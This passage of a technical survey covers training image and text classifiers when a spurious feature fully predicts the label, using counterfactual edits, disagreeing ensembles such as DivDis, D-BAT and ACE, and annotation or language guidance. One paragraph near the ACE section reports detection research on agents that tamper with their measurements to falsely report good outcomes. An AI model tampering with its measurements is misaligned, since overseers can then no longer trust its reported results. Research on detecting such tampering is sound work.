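The first term keeps the change small and the last keeps the number of changed pixels low. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the existing classifier gives the target label, and $\hat{q}$ is high when the picture resembles the target class. The other symbols are weights. The researchers then train a new classifier on the edited pictures and target labels, and test it on unedited pictures with their true labels.

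Wrong labels can help because the targets are random. In Waterbirds, a landbird photographed on land is as likely to get the target "waterbird" as "landbird". Only the edit now predicts the label, since nothing in the original photograph does, including the background. If the edit adds traces of a waterbird to the bird, the new classifier learns about birds.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 64.97% with standard training to 76.05%. The same procedure scored between 56.58% and 63.04% with ordinary adversarial perturbations or with counterfactual edits made without the realism term, so random labels alone do not explain the improvement. The experiments do not test complete correlation, because the training set includes 56 waterbirds on land. The network had also been pretrained on other photographs.

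Doing so would probably cause trouble, because a classifier trained on the fully correlated digits recognises a 1 by its green colour. The natural way to make it classify a red 0 as a 1 is therefore to turn the 0 green. The term for realism does not prevent this, because every 1 in the training set is green. The edited picture is a green 0 with the label 1, and training a classifier on such pictures reinforces the colour rule. Jung and colleagues would label the same picture 0. When the label is 1, an edit that changes the digit's shape to a 1 would be welcome, because it would make the label correct.

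*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) describes counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), in which a teacher, either a person or another program, labels each edited picture by comparing it with the original. If the core feature has changed, the picture gets the target label, and otherwise it keeps the original label. A red 0 recoloured green would still be labelled 0. After retraining, recolouring should no longer change the classifier's prediction, so the next round of edits has to change something else.

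This still works when the generator changes the core feature, as long as the teacher notices. To choose between versions of the classifier when the held-out images have the same correlation, Bender and colleagues measure the share of edits that the teacher judges to have really changed the core feature. The procedure does not require conflicting images, but its generator must be able to draw them. The teacher supplies the missing information. In reproducible experiments, the teacher can be a network trained on data without the spurious correlation, but someone facing the problem in practice would not have such a network.

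*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that CFKD gave the best average accuracy across groups on six of nine datasets. It gave no improvement on one version of Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals. The study notes that people without expert training find it hard to judge whether an edited tissue image is realistic or which label it deserves. Judging can also take a lot of effort, and *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) proposes grouping similar edits so that a teacher judges each group once. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) says that slow generation and poor edits had previously limited CFKD.

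### Diffusion models

Large diffusion models are trained on many more images than the user's dataset contains, so a model trained on pictures of dogs in many places can draw a dog on a sofa even if every dog in the user's dataset stands on grass. This adds outside information, which has its own correlations. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) warns that text-guided editors infer how attributes are related from correlations in their training data, so even a minor edit can change something else.

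Several methods that use such models still depend on conflicting images at another step. *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) starts from training images that a standard classifier gets wrong. It keeps the region that misled the classifier, such as the bed behind a dog, and uses Stable Diffusion to repaint the rest with the true label as a prompt. This raised worst-group accuracy from 62.2% to 75.3% on a dataset of cats and dogs. If the correlation is complete, however, the classifier may get every training image right, leaving none to repaint. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) uses a diffusion model to infer the spurious feature of each image, but it finishes with a method that improves accuracy on the worst group, which cannot work if that group has no images.

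*DDB* (2025) edits chosen regions of an image, then discards bad results, partly using a standard classifier's predictions. This filter is a sensible guard against edits that damage the object. But when every training example carries the correlation, the standard classifier would probably judge an edited image by its background, and could reject the images needed to break the correlation.

Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, tested a diffusion model under complete correlation, without using outside pictures. They trained it on simple drawings in which colour, shape, scale and orientation always went together. Early in training, it produced many new combinations, but the drawings were poor. Late in training, it copied the data almost perfectly, including the correlation. In between, it drew recognisable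 objects in new combinations, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had in the training data. They found this interval using a classifier trained on every combination, which the user would again lack, but they also discuss other signals for when to stop.

These drawings have no labels, so changing the core feature cannot make a label wrong. Scimeca and colleagues use them only as images on which a group of classifiers should give different answers. The drawings modestly reduced reliance on colour, from all 100 classifiers to between 89% and 96% of them, depending on how the researchers measured disagreement. Real images with uncorrelated features did little better, leaving 84% to 99% relying on colour. Most of the classifiers that gave up colour switched to scale, and at most 2% relied on shape.

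## Training several classifiers that disagree and choosing one

The shape rule and the colour rule predict different labels for a green 0, even if nobody has labelled it. Researchers can therefore use such images to train two classifiers that both fit the labelled images but give different answers on the unlabelled ones. Ideally, one classifier learns colour and the other learns shape. The researchers then use outside information, such as the correct label of one green 0, to choose between them. LAD has to assume before training that the easier feature is the spurious one, whereas this approach postpones that decision until there are classifiers to compare.

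Getting the classifiers to differ in a useful way is hard. Networks that start from different random weights usually all learn colour, because they share a simplicity bias. The near-optimal set (every classifier that fits the training data) contains the shape rule but also an enormous number of useless ones.

### Classifiers that respond to different pixels

Teney and colleagues, who devised the four-block collages, proposed an early method of this kind in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. It uses no unlabelled images. It trains several classifiers side by side on the labelled ones and penalises any two that respond to the same parts of the input. Let $\nabla_x f_i(x)$ be the gradient of classifier $i$'s score for its predicted label with respect to the input $x$, which shows how strongly the score depends on each input value. The penalty for classifiers $i$ and $j$ rises with the dot product

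$$\nabla_x f_i(x) \cdot \nabla_x f_j(x)$$

which is large when the two gradients point the same way.

If one classifier uses only the digit in a collage and another uses only the clothing, their gradients involve different pixels, so the dot product is zero. But it is also zero for two classifiers that use different pixels of the same digit. A group of classifiers can therefore avoid the penalty even if they all use only the digit, which may be why the method needs so many classifiers.

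Lee and colleagues introduced a rival method, DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate* and compared the two methods on the collages. Each score below is the best any classifier in the group reached when only that block matched the label. Guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teney and colleagues, 8 classifiers | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
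| Teney and colleagues, 16 classifiers | 96.6% | 72.1% | 64.6% | 58.4% |
| DivDis, 2 classifiers | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| DivDis, 4 classifiers | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Both methods learned to use more than the digit, though neither did well on the photographs. DivDis needed fewer classifiers, but it also had extra information from unlabelled collages in which the four blocks were uncorrelated. With up to 96 classifiers, the gradient method did better than DivDis.

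The gradient method is sensitive to image size. The original collages measure only 16 × 16 pixels. When Lee and colleagues doubled the width and height, the accuracy of their own implementation of the method, with 16 classifiers, fell to about 50% on everything except the digit, while that of DivDis changed little. For ordinary photographs, Teney and colleagues compute the gradients with respect to features from a fixed, pretrained network instead of pixels. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues object that the classifiers then cannot use any feature the pretrained network has discarded.

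Collages also suit the method because each feature has its own block. In an image of a coloured digit, colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so training two classifiers to use different parts of the image would not separate the two features.

Yunis's thesis also avoids unlabelled images. It trains networks one after another and projects out singular vectors (the main directions in which a layer transforms its input), so that each new network has to find other directions. This worked on MNIST-CIFAR, whose images join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck, but did not scale to larger problems.

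### Classifiers that answer differently on unlabelled images

DivDis compares the classifiers' answers and ignores which pixels they use. It trains one network with a shared body and several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a classifier. Every head learns to predict the labels of the training images. The program also shows the heads a set of unlabelled images from the intended use and penalises each pair of heads by the mutual information between their answers:

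$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j) \,\|\, p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)\big)$$

Here $p(\hat{y}_i, \hat{y}_j)$ is how often each pair of predictions occurs across the unlabelled images, and $p(\hat{y}_i)\,p(\hat{y}_j)$ is how often it would occur if the two heads' predictions were independent. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much these two distributions differ. The penalty is zero when one head's prediction gives no information about the other's.

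A head could achieve this by giving every unlabelled image the same label. To prevent that, DivDis adds $D_{\text{KL}}(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y))$, which keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix $p(y)$, such as the mix of labels in the training set. The full objective is

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} \mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}(f_i, f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

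where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights that the user sets.

Pagliardini and colleagues penalise agreement directly in their method, diversity-by-disagreement training (D-BAT). They train one network in the standard way, then train another to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled images. With two classes, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

$$A(x) = -\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

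where $p_1(0)$ is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The sum in the brackets is the probability that the two networks disagree if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities. The second network minimises its training loss plus $\alpha$ times this penalty. With more than two classes, D-BAT treats the first network's answer as one class and all other answers as the other.

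D-BAT trains a second network to fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first as much as possible on the new images. If some rule is correct on both the training images and the new ones, the first network's error on the new images cannot exceed its disagreement with the rule that fits the training labels but differs most from the network on those images. The second network is trained to be that rule, so it gives an estimate of the first network's worst-case error and is also a candidate to replace it.

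### The two penalties on four images

To see how the penalties differ, suppose the labelled images are red 0s and green 1s, and the first classifier has learned colour. There are four unlabelled images, and each classifier gives its chosen label 99% probability. All the second classifiers in the table give each label to two images, so DivDis's penalty for an uneven mix of labels is zero.

| Unlabelled images | Second classifier's answers | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty |
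|---|---|---|---|
| red 0, green 0, red 1, green 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 (shape) | 0.00 | 1.97 |
| red 0, green 0, red 1, green 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 (opposite of colour) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| green 0, green 0, red 1, red 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 (shape) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| green 0, green 0, red 1, red 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 (half right) | 0.00 | 1.97 |

When the unlabelled images are balanced, colour and shape agree on two of them and disagree on the other two, so their answers are independent. DivDis therefore favours the shape rule. D-BAT penalises the shape rule for agreeing with colour on the red 0 and the green 1, and favours a classifier that reverses every answer of the colour rule. That classifier still uses only colour, which is why Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement.

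When every unlabelled image is mismatched, the shape rule always contradicts the colour rule. This is ideal for D-BAT, but under DivDis the shape rule is as bad as a copy of the colour rule, because either rule's answer can be predicted from the other's. DivDis instead favours a classifier that gets half the images wrong.

The reversed colour rule also gets every training label wrong, and D-BAT's original argument excludes such classifiers. Among classifiers that answer correctly on red 0s and green 1s, the shape rule disagrees with colour the most in both sets. The conflict arises because D-BAT replaces the requirement to fit the training labels with a weighted sum. The penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled red 0 is 3.92 when both classifiers are 99% confident, and it grows with confidence, so it works against fitting the training labels. A small $\alpha$ reduces the conflict but also weakens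 the pressure to disagree.

With a larger set of unlabelled images, neither penalty rules out heads that divide the images arbitrarily. Suppose half of a balanced set is mismatched, and one head predicts from shape on mismatched digits that slant left and from colour on those that slant right, while the other head does the reverse. If slant is unrelated to colour or shape, the heads' predictions are independent and DivDis's penalty is zero, yet each head gets a quarter of the images wrong. D-BAT's penalty is the same for this pair as for the colour and shape rules, because both pairs disagree on the same images. The penalties therefore work only if the useful division is easier for networks to learn than arbitrary ones.

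### Results when the correlation is complete

Lee and colleagues made a fully correlated version of Waterbirds by deleting the 240 of the 4,795 training images in which the bird and background did not match. They used the original validation images, which include all four combinations of bird and background, as the unlabelled set. Their method, DivDis, reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% with two heads. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8% and the gradient method of Teney and colleagues scored 33.4%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

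Using DivDis's selection procedure to choose the better member of the ordinary ensemble raised the ensemble's score only to 36.0%, because both members rely on the background. DivDis's improvement therefore comes mostly from making the classifiers differ.

On MNIST-CIFAR, where the photograph is the intended feature, DivDis scored over 75%. Standard training and two methods that give extra weight to difficult groups of examples did no better than 50%. DivDis clearly used the photographs, but its score was well below GoogLeNet's 95.4% on the photographs alone.

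The results on faces were more mixed. The researchers took four pairs of attributes from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, and made one attribute in each pair predict the other perfectly in training. DivDis had the best worst-group accuracy on three of the four pairs. It scored 73.5% on heavy make-up, with large lips as the spurious feature, against 23.0% for standard training. On wavy hair, with high cheekbones as the spurious feature, it scored 67.1%, against 71.9% for standard training. Making the heads differ can lower accuracy when standard training already finds much of the intended feature.

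Lee and colleagues also tried DivDis on the chest X-rays in which a drain often indicates a collapsed lung. They measured how well a classifier ranks diseased patients above healthy ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For patients without a drain, the score rose from 0.717 to 0.737. This improvement is small, and it required suspecting the drains in advance, because they chose the unlabelled X-rays so that half showed a drain.

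### Choosing between the classifiers

Labels are most useful for images on which the heads disagree. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by the total difference between the heads' outputs, has a person label the top few, and keeps the head with the most correct predictions. On MNIST-CIFAR, one label was enough to find the better head. Labelling 32 randomly chosen images also worked.

For random labels, Lee and colleagues give a number that is sufficient to choose the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

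$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. With two heads, a difference of 50 points and a 5% risk of choosing wrongly, this comes to 36 labels. The formula has to cover heads that make errors of every kind. If one head follows colour exactly, the other follows shape exactly and half the images are mismatched, a single mismatched image settles the choice. Five random images include at least one of those 97% of the time.

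Choosing a head takes few labels. On fully correlated Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four labels outperformed both adding 128 labelled images to standard training and retraining the last layer of a finished network on them. DivDis used its labels only to pick between two rules, whereas the other methods had to learn from those few images what a waterbird looks like on land.

A person can sometimes choose a head without any new labels. Lee and colleagues drew heat maps showing which region of a training image each head relied on. In MNIST-CIFAR, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other head's map highlighted the photograph, so anyone who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could pick the right head from a single image. Heat maps would be less useful for coloured digits, because a colour classifier and a shape classifier may both highlight the pen strokes.

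### What the unlabelled images have to contain

This works only if some of the unlabelled images break the correlation. If they come from the same biased source as the training set, the colour and shape rules give the same label for every image, just as they do on held-back images. Training the heads to disagree then pushes them to differ in ways unrelated to colour or shape.

Benoit and colleagues varied the share of unlabelled images in which the spurious feature agreed with the label from 0% to 100%. On MNIST-CIFAR, D-BAT did best at 0% and DivDis at 50%, as expected from the four-image example. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points at other shares, and both methods approached chance as the share neared 100%. Adjusting the weight on the disagreement penalty did not make up for an unsuitable share.

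They also proved the effect for points in a square. The true rule separates left from right, the spurious rule separates top from bottom, and the labelled points lie only in the two quarters where the rules agree. They assumed that the first classifier had learned the spurious rule and worked out what the second would learn if it could use only a straight line through the centre.

- If all unlabelled points lie in the two quarters where the rules disagree, D-BAT finds the true boundary. DivDis finds a line at 45 degrees, which cuts the unlabelled points in half.
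- If the unlabelled points cover the square evenly, DivDis finds the true boundary. D-BAT reverses the spurious rule and gets every training point wrong.

The effect was much weaker on photographs of faces. These are accuracies on the fully correlated CelebA data, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature:

| Method | 0% agree | 50% agree | 100% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |
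| DivDis, one classifier at a time | 84.8% | 86.1% | 73.2% |

Each method again did best where the theory predicts, but moving between 0% and 50% changed its accuracy by less than two points. Having no mismatched images in the unlabelled set lowered accuracy by about ten points or more, so for these faces, including some mismatched images mattered far more than including the ideal share.

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from training more than two classifiers on datasets with one prominent spurious feature each. On fully correlated Waterbirds, DivDis with its second-best pretrained network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two classifiers and 48.4% with five. D-BAT, with its own second-best network, stayed at 57.1% throughout. With as many as 64 classifiers, the accuracy of DivDis dropped. Extra classifiers do seem to help when there are more features to find. On the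 collages, where four features predict the label, going from two classifiers to four raised DivDis's accuracy on house numbers from 66.5% to 75.1%.

The choice of network mattered more than the number of classifiers. Replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points, and no network was best on both datasets that Benoit and colleagues compared. The network that scored highest on ImageNet performed poorly with both methods. These results would be expected if the penalties allow many ways of dividing the unlabelled images and the network's inductive bias determines which one the classifiers learn.

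### ACE: disagreeing only where it is likely

The company Aligned AI had been working on the same problem with a proprietary algorithm, so outsiders could not reproduce its results. Its benchmark consists of photographs of faces with a word printed on them. In the labelled images, happy faces carry the word HAPPY and sad faces carry the word SAD, so the labels fit both the expression and the text. Some unlabelled images pair a face with the wrong word, and the task is to learn one classifier for the expression and another for the text. The company also reported progress on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the training levels. An agent trained on those levels tends to learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

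Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), two of whom worked at Aligned AI, describe the Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The paper describes the method as "patent pending" and gives its loss function, training settings and a procedure for choosing between trained versions. It reports no results on the faces benchmark or CoinRun, so it does not confirm the company's earlier results.

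ACE asks the user for a lower bound on the mix rate, the share of unlabelled images on which the two features disagree. The mix rate is 100% minus the share of agreeing images that Benoit and colleagues vary. Training with two heads and two classes then repeats three steps:

1. For each unlabelled image, the program multiplies the probability that head 1 gives to label 0 by the probability that head 2 gives to label 1. It puts the $k$ images with the highest products in a set $T_{01}$.
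2. It does the same with the labels reversed to get a set $T_{10}$. The lower bound determines $k$. If the bound is 50% and the user expects both kinds of disagreement equally often, each set gets a quarter of the unlabelled images.
3. It trains the heads to disagree more confidently on these images, while both continue to fit the labelled ones.

The loss on the unlabelled images is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{01}} \big[\ell(0 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(1 \mid x, \theta_2)\big] + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{x \in T_{10}} \big[\ell(1 \mid x, \theta_1) + \ell(0 \mid x, \theta_2)\big]$$

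where $\ell(y \mid x, \theta_i)$ is the loss of head $i$ on image $x$ if the label were $y$. At the start of training the bound is zero, and the program raises it step by step to the chosen value. Small accidental differences between the heads can then grow into a consistent division.

In the balanced four-image example, a bound of 50% makes each set contain one image. If the heads have learned colour and shape, the program picks the green 0 and the red 1, on which they already disagree, and leaves out the red 0 and green 1. The loss is then close to zero and doesn't conflict with the training labels. When all four images are mismatched, colour and shape again have almost no loss. But so does colour paired with the half-right classifier from the table, because the two disagree on one green 0 and one red 1. When the bound is too low, minimising the loss can therefore produce the right classifier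 but doesn't guarantee it.

Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of rules reaches the lowest possible loss exactly when the bound for each kind of disagreement is no higher than its true rate, though they note that other solutions can reach the same minimum. With DivDis, the correct pair reaches the lowest possible loss only at the mix rate where the features are independent, which is 50% when the classes are balanced. With D-BAT, it does so only at a mix rate of 100%.

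The experiments used six fully correlated datasets, including MNIST-CIFAR, Waterbirds and a set of sentence pairs, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With its bound at 50%, ACE outperformed DivDis and D-BAT at every mix rate of 50% or more but did poorly below that. With its bound at 10%, it was the best method at a mix rate of 10% but got worse as the rate rose. The score averaged each method's accuracy on the intended and spurious features, and the researchers used test labels to match heads to features, so it measures whether the two rules are among the candidates, not whether a user would pick the right one.

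ACE also worked when some training images broke the correlation. On ordinary Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 70.9% with the 50% bound, compared with 67.7% for DivDis and 51.1% for standard training. Its other head recognised the background with 90.7% accuracy, compared with 72.9% for DivDis, so ACE separated the two features more cleanly.

To set the bound, the researchers suggest training with a range of values and choosing the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-back images, both labelled and unlabelled. This gave a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on photographs. However, they chose the cut-off with knowledge of the true mix rates and test accuracies, and call the rule "somewhat ad-hoc". The method also requires many training runs.

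ACE does not rule out arbitrary disagreement, such as heads that divide the mismatched digits by slant. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that heads may disagree about unrelated features, but argue that training for confident answers partly addresses this. It pushes the boundary between a head's two labels into regions with few images, where they assume the boundaries of concepts people care about also lie. If slant varies gradually from digit to digit, a boundary based on slant would run through a region with many images, so ACE should tend to avoid it. Training for confident answers would not discourage a boundary based on a spurious feature that divides the images into two neat clusters.

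The last experiment with ACE shows that knowing how the features can disagree may remove the need for labels when choosing between heads. The task is to detect when an agent has tampered with its measurements so that they falsely report a good outcome. On the labelled data, the measurements always match the outcome. On the unlabelled data, they may report success when the outcome is bad, but the agent never tampers when the outcome is good. ACE therefore needs only one of its two sets, and the head that answers "bad" where the heads disagree must be tracking the outcome.

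On one of two benchmarks, ACE came within one percentage point of the best existing method, which looks for measurements that contradict each other. On the other, ACE clearly beat simpler methods but not the best one. ACE does not use contradictions between measurements, so it might still work against an agent that tampers with all the measurements consistently.

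## Telling the learner which feature matters

Researchers who train disagreeing classifiers can leave the choice between colour and shape until the end. Someone who already knows what the labels mean can instead supply that knowledge during training, by marking part of each image, describing the task in words, labelling some images that break the correlation, or removing features inside the network. Each option requires different knowledge, and some work only if someone has noticed the spurious feature.

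### Marking regions of the image

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, ask a person to mark the pixels that should not matter. Let $A_{nd}$ be 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

$$-\sum_{n,k} y_{nk} \log \hat{y}_{nk} + \lambda_1 \sum_{n,d} \left( A_{nd} \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \right)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

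Here $y_{nk}$ is 1 if $k$ is the correct label for image $n$, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the network gives to label $k$, and $\theta_i$ are the network's parameters. The first term is the usual loss on the labels, and the last keeps the parameters small. The new middle term is a penalty that grows when a small change to a marked pixel would change the network's probabilities.

The logarithm keeps the penalty active when the network is confident. Suppose there are two labels, and the network computes the probability $p$ of one of them from a score $s$. The gradient of the sum of the two log probabilities is then $(1 - 2p)$ times the gradient of $s$. This gradient stays large when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, whereas the gradient of $p$ itself almost vanishes.

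Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on Decoy MNIST, in which each digit image has a 4 × 4 grey square in a random corner. In training, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so every 0 has a white square and every 9 a nearly black one. In testing, the shade is random. A small network with standard training scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the network was trained with the penalty and the squares were marked in every training image, its test accuracy matched the 96% it reached on ordinary MNIST.

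This problem is easier than the coloured digits, where standard training scores close to 10% or below. A network that scores 55% with random squares must already use much of the digit's shape. A different network, in *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), scored 72.5% after standard training even though its images had a square in all four corners. Ross and colleagues suggest that the decoy is not very simple and the digits are not very complex.

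Choosing the weight $\lambda_1$ could be a problem under complete correlation, because held-out images contain the same decoys and so can't be used to detect a penalty that is too weak. The researchers recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty is about as large as the loss on the labels. In their tests, being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference.

Marking a small share of the images can be enough. Another experiment used tiny images whose labels fitted two rules perfectly, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Without marks, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in roughly 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made them learn the other rule. Marking 50 images was enough if every training batch included some of them.

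The penalty restricts only the slope of the network's output at the training images, so a network could satisfy it and still rely on the marked pixels. On Decoy MNIST, for example, a rule that jumps halfway between neighbouring shades has zero slope at all ten training shades but still predicts the digit from the square. The network evidently did not learn such a rule there, but changing the marked pixels during training would guard against it. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) tested this on harder images, in which a coloured patch reveals the label and randomly swaps places with the digit. The gradient penalty beat standard training, as did two methods that make a network's predictions robust to changes in the marked region. Combining the penalty with either of these methods worked far better than using one alone.

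Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, reverse the marking. A person marks a region that is enough to justify the label, such as a bird's beak, and training alternates between two stages:

1. The whole network learns from the full image and its label in the standard way.
2. The program blanks out everything outside the marked region and records the features that the network extracts from what is left. It then adjusts one added layer so that the full image produces similar features.

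They keep the stages separate because they suspect that a combined loss, like that of Ross and colleagues, can pull the same parameters in opposite directions. They tested both methods on small datasets in which the position or colour of an added square also revealed the class. The test images had no squares, and random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Task | Training images | Standard training | Gradient penalty | Tao and Shokri |
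|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon foxes and cats | 50 | 62.0% | 57.3% | 72.9% |
| Cartoon foxes and cats | 1,000 | 60.1% | 60.5% | 72.8% |
| Triangles pointing up or down | 100 | 60.6% | 57.5% | 78.4% |
| Two similar bird species | 60 | 69.8% | 73.3% | 87.8% |

The gradient penalty did much worse here than on Decoy MNIST, perhaps because the datasets are so small. The new method did best on every task, but the squares still harmed it. Increasing the number of fox and cat images from 50 to 1,000 left its accuracy unchanged, whereas the same increase raised it from 75.0% to 90.3% on images without squares. Tao and Shokri acknowledge that their method cannot make a network use only the marked reasons. The test is also mild, since a missing square does not point to the wrong answer.

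The gradient penalty requires the annotator to know where the spurious feature is in each marked image. The two-stage method requires them to know where the core feature is, which may take an expert when the difference is as small as a beak. Drawing a box around a region costs about three times as much as giving a label, at the crowdsourcing prices that Tao and Shokri quote.

### Describing the task in words

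A short description can replace the hand-drawn marks if another model can find what it describes in the image. In *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) use CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned web images to judge how well a picture matches a phrase. For Waterbirds, they give it the phrases "a photo of a bird" and "an image of a bird". A standard technique then produces a heat map of the regions that contribute most to the match, with a value $a$ between 0 and 1 for each pixel.

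They train an ordinary image classifier with a version of the gradient penalty that multiplies each pixel's gradient by $1 - a$, which penalises the classifier more for relying on the background than for relying on the bird. The classifier still has to learn from the labels what distinguishes a waterbird from a landbird, and it does not need CLIP after training.

On a version of Waterbirds with complete correlation, the accuracies were these:

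| Method | Average over the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.8% | 34.3% |
| CLIP alone, given the class names | 73.2% | 43.5% |
| Classifier that learns its own attention map | 72.2% | 41.6% |
| Classifier guided by the phrases | 79.7% | 56.7% |

The phrases helped considerably, but worst-group accuracy was only slightly above chance, compared with 76.5% when 5% of the training images broke the correlation. The region that most influenced the classifier was on the bird in 59% of test images with guidance and 46% after standard training, so the guidance often failed to make the classifier rely mainly on the bird.

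Petryk and colleagues also tried training a classifier to recognise the background instead of the bird. They kept the training images and labels, changed the test labels to refer to the background, and used phrases such as "a photo of a landscape". Worst-group accuracy on backgrounds rose from 72.9% with standard training to 80.2%. The same training set therefore produced a better bird classifier or a better background classifier, depending on the phrases.

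However, the researchers also used outside information besides the phrases. They tuned their settings on validation images in which half of each kind of bird appeared on the wrong background, and they used a penalty ten times as strong for birds as for backgrounds. Validation seems to have affected the results for standard training too. Its accuracy averaged 69.8% on birds and 86.75% on backgrounds. These add up to more than 156%, but a single classifier cannot exceed 150% with two classes. Both tasks used the same training images and settings, so the researchers probably kept a different version of the network for each task, chosen with validation labels for that task. Someone with only fully correlated images could not make that choice and might see smaller gains.

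The person needs to know what the label is about and have a name that CLIP can use to find it. They don't need to know that the background is misleading. The method fails when CLIP's heat map misses the object, as it did for some birds and for meat on cluttered plates.

### Labelling images that break the correlation

A set of labelled images in which the two features are unrelated may be too small to train a whole network. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson use such a set to retrain only the last layer, which computes each label's score as a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract. They first train a network on the biased data in the standard way, then replace its last layer with one fitted to equal numbers of images from every combination of label and spurious feature.

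On ordinary Waterbirds, where 5% of training images break the correlation, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. The balanced set came from the validation images, which include 133 waterbirds on land, so its four equal groups had at most 532 images in total.

The method can work only if the earlier layers still encode the core feature. When the spurious correlation is complete, a network can fit the training labels without encoding that feature. In two settings, Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether the earlier layers still encode it.

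They first trained a network on fully correlated Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network could recognise the birds, but the background usually had more influence on its predictions. However, the network had been pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to recognise birds before it saw any of these images.

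The other experiment used no pretraining. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 at the top and something harder to classify at the bottom, and the trained networks relied only on the top half. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify the bottom half using features from the last convolutional layer, before the final weighted sum. This classifier succeeded when the bottom half was a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress. When the bottom half was a photograph of a car or truck, the features contained much less of the information needed to identify it.

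These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues, who also joined images of digits to images of vehicles, but they show that a network's predictions can ignore a feature that its internal layers still encode. Whether the layers encode the core feature seems to depend on how much harder it is to learn than the spurious one. Even when they do, the learner still needs the balanced labels to find it among the other features, and this search takes more labels than choosing between two finished classifiers.

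To build a balanced set, someone must know each image's correct label and spurious feature, or have a source of labelled images in which the two are unrelated.

### Removing features inside a language model

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) presents SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects what a trained classifier has learned and removes the parts that should not matter. SHIFT is meant for training data in which the spurious correlation is complete. The paper tests it on short professional biographies that the classifier must label "professor" or "nurse". In the training set, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman.

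The classifier uses the internal activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. An activation is a long list of numbers, and single numbers in it rarely have a clear meaning. Marks and colleagues therefore use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

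Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to capture. For any one text, most of the $f_i$ are zero. The method then has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on the biased biographies in the standard way.
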